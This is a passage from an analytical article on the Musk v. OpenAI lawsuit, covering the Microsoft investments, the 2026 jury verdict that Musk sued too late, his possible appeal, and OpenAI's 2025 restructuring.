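
Microsoft's returns were capped at 20 times its investment in the 2019 deal and six times in the two later deals, so by that measure the terms became stricter. But the 2023 cap rose by 20% a year, a rate that would double it in about four years. Musk's lawyers stressed this growth and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's intellectual property. Steven Molo, his lead counsel, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". It was much larger and had a rising cap, but the 2019 deal already included exclusive rights, closed models and capped returns. If those features broke the terms of Musk's gifts, they did so four years before he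 says the breach occurred.

### Closed models

The 2019 ban on open-sourcing a model is the clearest departure from openness in the record, because its purpose was commercial. OpenAI responds that Musk never expected full openness. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned him that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous, and Musk forwarded the message to the other founders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup."

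When OpenAI quoted this email in the main text of its 2024 post, it left out the end of the sentence, where Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong, gives the full sentence. Sutskever was also discussing the danger that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might use published research to build an unsafe AI. The exchange therefore shows that Musk accepted secrecy for safety, which his own definition of the Founding Agreement allows, but not that he accepted it to protect a licensee's sales.

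An earlier email is worse for Musk's case. Altman's plan of 24 June 2015, which Musk agreed to, included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk has good evidence that OpenAI's conduct on openness changed, but the plan he relies on having accepted left the founders free to decide what to share.

Molo also accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. The trial barely tested this, because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety.

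### Insiders' gains and the nonprofit's control

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever's was worth about $7 billion. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. But Musk's lawyers showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in other companies, including Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras, that had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

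The certificate's bar on private gain covers only the nonprofit, but Brockman and Sutskever hold shares in the for-profit company. Musk's argument therefore depends on the nonprofit's property having helped create that wealth, and the 2019 transfer gives him grounds for saying it did. Altman's June 2015 plan also helps him. It promised researchers "significant financial upside" that would be "uncorrelated to what they build", because they would receive shares in Y Combinator. The value of shares in the company that sells the models does depend on what they build. This is one of Musk's stronger points, and it does not depend on the definition of open source.

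Musk also argued that the nonprofit had lost real control. In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". The nonprofit still has formal control, but Musk's lawyers pointed to Microsoft's role in Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

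Molo told the jury that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). He overstated the point, because Musk had the burden of proof. Altman's firing is some evidence of who held power at OpenAI in 2023, but little evidence of what he promised in 2015. Musk also had credibility problems. Eddy said no document or other witness corroborated his account, and Bloomberg's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) judged that his three days on the stand had cast some doubt on it.

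### The nonprofit's $200 billion stake

OpenAI's main reply to all these charges was that the nonprofit had become very rich. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit company at about $130 billion, and by the trial its lawyers put it at roughly $200 billion. They argued that the defendants had created one of the best-funded charities in the world, rather than stealing one.

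Molo answered that a bank robber who takes a million dollars is not excused because he "left $100 million in the bank". He added that the OpenAI Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial. He also said it mainly made grants and did not do AI research.

The robbery comparison leaves out where the money came from. The nonprofit did not have $200 billion before Microsoft invested. Its donors had given about $133 million in five years, roughly a hundredth of the $13 billion that Microsoft put in between 2019 and 2023. Without some for-profit arm, there would probably have been far less to take. The certificate's wording also helps OpenAI more than Molo acknowledged, because the stated purpose is to "provide funding" for AI work, and a foundation that makes grants for AI research would fit that purpose.

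But the size of the foundation's stake is relevant mainly to how much harm a breach did, and less to whether there was one. If Musk gave on condition that OpenAI stay open and enrich no insiders, the foundation's wealth doesn't meet either condition.

### What Microsoft knew

To hold Microsoft liable for aiding a breach, Musk had to prove that the company actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help. Suspicion was not enough, though a jury could infer knowledge from the circumstances. Microsoft's motion for summary judgment contested only the knowledge requirement.

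Musk's best document is a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, written while the company's executives were discussing Altman's plans for a commercial venture. Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes of an executives' meeting in October 2020 record a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI), and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to think through Musk's view of "closed openai".

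Musk had no testimony that anyone had told Microsoft of a duty to him. In each of the three investment deals, OpenAI had assured Microsoft that it was breaking no obligation to a third party. Gonzalez Rogers still found "considerable evidence" of Microsoft's knowledge and let the claim go to trial. Scott's email is good evidence that an informed outsider thought donors would object, but weaker evidence that Microsoft knew of binding conditions, because Scott was guessing at the donors' motives and asking what they had been told.

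At trial, Nadella said Microsoft had taken a big risk on OpenAI. Musk's side emphasized his remark, made around the time of Altman's firing, that Microsoft was above, below and around OpenAI. Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lawyer, said Nadella had meant support for OpenAI and for Microsoft's own customers, not control. Cohen also argued that Microsoft had investigated before investing and found no special conditions on Musk's gifts.

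### Unclean hands

OpenAI also raised a defence of "unclean hands", on which the jurors did not rule. It allows a court to refuse relief to a claimant who has himself acted wrongly in the matter. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees to build a rival. It had already complained publicly that he borrowed its researchers in early 2017 to work on Tesla's Autopilot driving software, then recruited one of them, Andrej Karpathy. In March 2023 Musk formed an AI company, xAI. Thirteen days later he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, when, by OpenAI's account, only OpenAI had a system of that level.

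Outside the jury's presence, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field. His conduct may cast doubt on his motives, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI kept its promises. He also asked that any damages, up to $134 billion, go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. If the defence had succeeded, the nonprofit would have lost that money because of its donor's conduct.

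## The verdict that Musk sued too late, and the effect on OpenAI's restructuring

To decide whether Musk had sued in time, the jurors compared what he knew with a set of dates. Gonzalez Rogers told them to allow three years for breach of charitable trust, two for unjust enrichment, and three for the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Counting back from the days on which Musk sued gives the cutoffs, which Local News Matters explained before the verdict:

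| Claim | Musk sued on | Time limit | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach of trust (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Under the discovery rule, the time to sue began when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. If that was before the cutoff, the claim failed regardless of its merits. Because of the "should have known" standard, the jurors could believe that Musk realised what had happened only in 2023 and still find against him, if a reasonable person with the same information would have realised before the cutoff.

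The cutoffs are counted back from the federal suit, not from the state suit that Musk dropped in June 2024. Counting from the state suit would have moved the three-year cutoff to the end of February 2021, just before Microsoft's second investment. That might have helped him a little, but the evidence most damaging to his case is older than either date.

### What Musk knew before August 2021

OpenAI argued before trial that Musk had known of the alleged wrongdoing since 2017. He had testified that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" that year, after which he stopped his quarterly payments. But Altman and Brockman then assured him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. The time to sue over a breach also can't start before the breach, and OpenAI had no for-profit arm until September 2018.

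The later evidence is much stronger. Gonzalez Rogers set out most of it in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*:

- On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the planned capped-profit company. Musk did not reply.
- On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement of OpenAI LP. Again Musk did not reply.
- On 11 March 2019, after press coverage of the new company, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm".
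- In July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment.
- In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk complained publicly that this looked like the reverse of openness, and called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk could say that he had not read what Altman sent him, but he had himself written about both of the terms he claimed to have set for his gifts. By September 2020, at least ten months before the earliest cutoff, he had written about a for-profit arm and complained that OpenAI was no longer open. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly brought up the "captured" post at trial.

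Musk also had a source close to OpenAI. In 2018 Zilis asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing", according to The Ringer (2026). The message does not show what she later told him, but it weakens any argument that he had no way of finding out.

Musk responded that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed too little. He knew that it had a for-profit arm, but said he did not know how high the arm's profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred to it. He testified that his awareness grew in three phases, the last "conveniently beginning around 2022", as The Ringer put it. He argued that only the $10 billion Microsoft deal of January 2023 revealed the breach.

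This argument has some force, because Musk's terms might have allowed a small for-profit arm with a tight cap but not a huge one. However, the discovery rule also covers what a claimant had reason to find out. A donor who learns that investors' returns are capped can ask how high the cap is, and nothing in the January order indicates that Musk asked.

Gonzalez Rogers's decision to let the claims go to trial despite this evidence does not conflict with the verdict. When she ruled in January, she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, and she cited a precedent that a defendant who seeks to win without a trial by arguing that the plaintiff had notice of the claim has an "extremely difficult burden". Her analysis of the three-year time limit concerned the fraud claim, which Musk later dropped, but much of the same evidence bore on the charitable trust claim.

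The later cutoff date for the unjust enrichment claim made OpenAI's defence even easier. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk made his last payment in September 2020, and the defendants told the jury that OpenAI had spent his money years before he sued.

### Why the issue was awkward for both sides

OpenAI denied wrongdoing but also had to argue that Musk had known about the alleged wrong early. It could hold both positions by arguing that if creating the for-profit arm broke a promise, Musk knew enough to sue by 2020. Still, this argument required OpenAI's lawyers to stress how visibly the laboratory had turned toward profit.

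Musk testified that the earlier Microsoft deals were harmless. This helped him argue that he had sued in time, but he then had to show that the 2023 deal was itself a breach, which was difficult because it mostly expanded arrangements that he said had not troubled him.

In his closing argument, Molo told the jurors that the defence would "wave around emails or term sheets" and asked them not to be tricked. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, answered that time limits exist because evidence gets lost and people forget. His team had counted 150 to 200 times when a witness said they could not remember, nearly all from witnesses on Musk's side. The count illustrates Savitt's point about why deadlines exist, but it does not show when Musk's deadline began to run.

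### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m., and a court official handed Gonzalez Rogers the note announcing their verdict at 10:23, WNYC reported. The verdict form put the time limits first, an order both sides had accepted. The jurors found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* explains that the claim against Microsoft then failed too, because it depended on the breach of trust claim. The jurors therefore never had to apply the separate cutoff of November 2021.

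Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench. She said she had always intended to accept the jury's verdict and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The jurors did not say which event should have alerted Musk, and they left the existence of a trust, the alleged breach, unjust enrichment and the unclean-hands defence undecided.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it!", which was the question the jury had answered. In another post, which he later deleted, he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The decision was in fact formally hers, not the jury's.

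### Grounds for appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In an ordinary jury trial, an appeals court defers heavily to the jury's findings of fact. But Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings of fact and state her legal conclusions separately. An appeals court will overturn her factual findings only if they are clearly wrong.

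Musk's chances on appeal therefore depend largely on the judge's written ruling. She told the parties it would be brief, Law360 reported. If she names the date by which Musk should have known and the evidence for it, he will find it very hard to show clear error. If she merely endorses the verdict, he can argue that she did not make the findings the rules require. Even then, an appeals court would more likely send the case back for fuller findings than rule in his favour.

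Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing is a factual question, according to Fortune (2026). Shubha Ghosh of Syracuse University said in the law college's *He Took Too Long* that such rulings can rarely be appealed because a time limit is "usually a clear rule". Ghosh's reason is weaker than the judge's because, although the length of the limit is clear, the date on which someone should have known of a wrong often isn't.

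Musk's most promising legal argument is that the 2023 deal started a new limitations period. California law recognises "continuous accrual", under which each breach of a recurring duty can have its own time limit. In the leading case, *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a customer complained that Canon kept charging him for test copies on leased copiers. The state's Supreme Court let him sue over the recent charges although he had known about earlier ones for years. Gonzalez Rogers cited the case in January on the discovery rule. Musk could argue that a trustee's duties last as long as the trust, and that the 2023 deal was a new breach. He sued about 19 months after that deal, within both time limits.

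The analogy is imperfect because Canon's charges were separate and repeated, whereas a court might see the 2023 deal as a further stage of the 2019 restructuring. Even if the argument succeeded, Musk could recover only for the 2023 breach, not for the staff transfer or the earlier licences. As Local News Matters described the jury instructions, they made the suit late if Musk had known of a claim at any time before the cutoff, which leaves little room for a new limitations period. A party generally can't appeal over instructions it accepted at trial, so Musk would have to show that his lawyers objected.

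Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after every claim in a case has ended. Other claims were still pending, so Molo said he would ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early.

### The remaining claims

Gonzalez Rogers had divided the case in April 2025 and sent only part of it to an early trial. In January 2026, nine counts remained for a second phase. Seven were under federal and California competition law, and the other two alleged unfair competition and false advertising. The second phase also included OpenAI's two counterclaims, for unfair competition and for interfering with its business prospects.

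The first trial probably made Musk's antitrust claims harder to prove. The judge remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Her remark was not a ruling, and on the day of the verdict it was unclear whether Musk would pursue those claims.

In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". The bid was part of his wider effort to stop OpenAI from restructuring.

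### The injunction and the bid

In late 2024 OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange. On 29 November Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have blocked the change until trial. He argued that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved the change and might never approve it.

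On 4 March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI from becoming a for-profit. She wrote that the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but did not by themselves show that Musk was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). At a hearing in February, she had called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk and had asked why he gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Toberoff replied that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

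The ruling was a partial win for OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial on the core claims and wrote that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. OpenAI could go ahead with its restructuring, but its investors had to consider that a court might later undo it.

Three weeks before that ruling, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board had rejected the offer. OpenAI's plan required the nonprofit to give up control in exchange for shares, and the attorneys general had to consider whether it would receive fair value. Musk's public offer made a much lower valuation harder to defend. But it also damaged his claim to be protecting a charity, because it would have transferred the charity's assets to private investors. The bid came up again at trial, where Gonzalez Rogers criticised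 Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

### The restructuring of 2025

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting Musk's case. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI had relied on it when recruiting them. That spring, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit, and his office said it did not see how the suit served the public interest.

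On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a decision it credited to discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The revised restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after both offices agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns.

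Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a right only to the profits left after investors reached their caps, not to a fixed percentage. In October 2025 it received about 26 percent of the new company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The nonprofit's share had probably fallen slightly by the trial, when its stake was worth roughly $200 billion in a company valued at about $852 billion, or between 23 and 24 percent. The Daily Journal reported that Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

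The nonprofit's control depends on whether its directors are willing to use it, not on the size of its stake. At the time of the verdict, the boards of the nonprofit and the company were identical except for one person, according to Local News Matters. Directors who approve a decision for the company are unlikely to overrule it when they meet as the nonprofit's board.

### The remedies Musk sought

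Musk changed what he was asking for three weeks before trial. In a notice filed on 16 January 2026, he had asked for more than $100 billion to be paid to him. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. On this calculation, OpenAI's share of the payment would have come from the nonprofit. Wazzan agreed under questioning that some of the nonprofit's economic interest "would transfer to Musk".

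On 7 April Musk said that he wanted nothing for himself. All the defendants' gains should go to the nonprofit, a sum that news reports put at $134 billion to $150 billion. He also asked the court to do the following:

- undo the October 2025 restructuring, which he called the "most fundamental" remedy;
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- supervise OpenAI's future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions.

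OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled he had no standing to do. It added that in California only a charity's director, enough of its members, or the attorney general may ask a court to remove a director. Musk had left the board in 2018.

OpenAI's best point was that Musk had let the restructuring go through. He knew the terms in September 2025 but did not try to block them, and he did not amend his complaint after the deal closed. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was "earlier" restructurings, not the one in 2025. In March 2026 Molo told the judge that the attorneys general's role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on remedies when the jury's note arrived, and the verdict ended the hearing.

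### How far the suit changed the plan

The attorneys general probably had more influence on the restructuring than Musk did. OpenAI needed them not to oppose it, whereas Musk had already failed to get an injunction. OpenAI says the attorneys general spent over a year reviewing the plans, which would mean they started before Musk asked for the injunction. OpenAI had an interest in stressing their role, because it was arguing that a court should not second-guess them. But the final terms support its account, since they give the attorneys general continuing oversight and Musk nothing.

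The timing is some evidence that the suit mattered. OpenAI reversed its plan two months after the judge warned of irreparable harm and four days after she let part of the case proceed. That ruling came too close to the reversal to explain a decision of that size, especially with the attorneys general already involved. The suit more likely added to the pressure by raising the risk that the restructuring would later be undone and by giving former employees a way to object in court. The bid may also have added pressure by making the price of control public.

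After the restructuring closed, the suit mainly created uncertainty. It had threatened both the new structure and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). Three days after the verdict, OpenAI was aiming to file for a listing within days or weeks.
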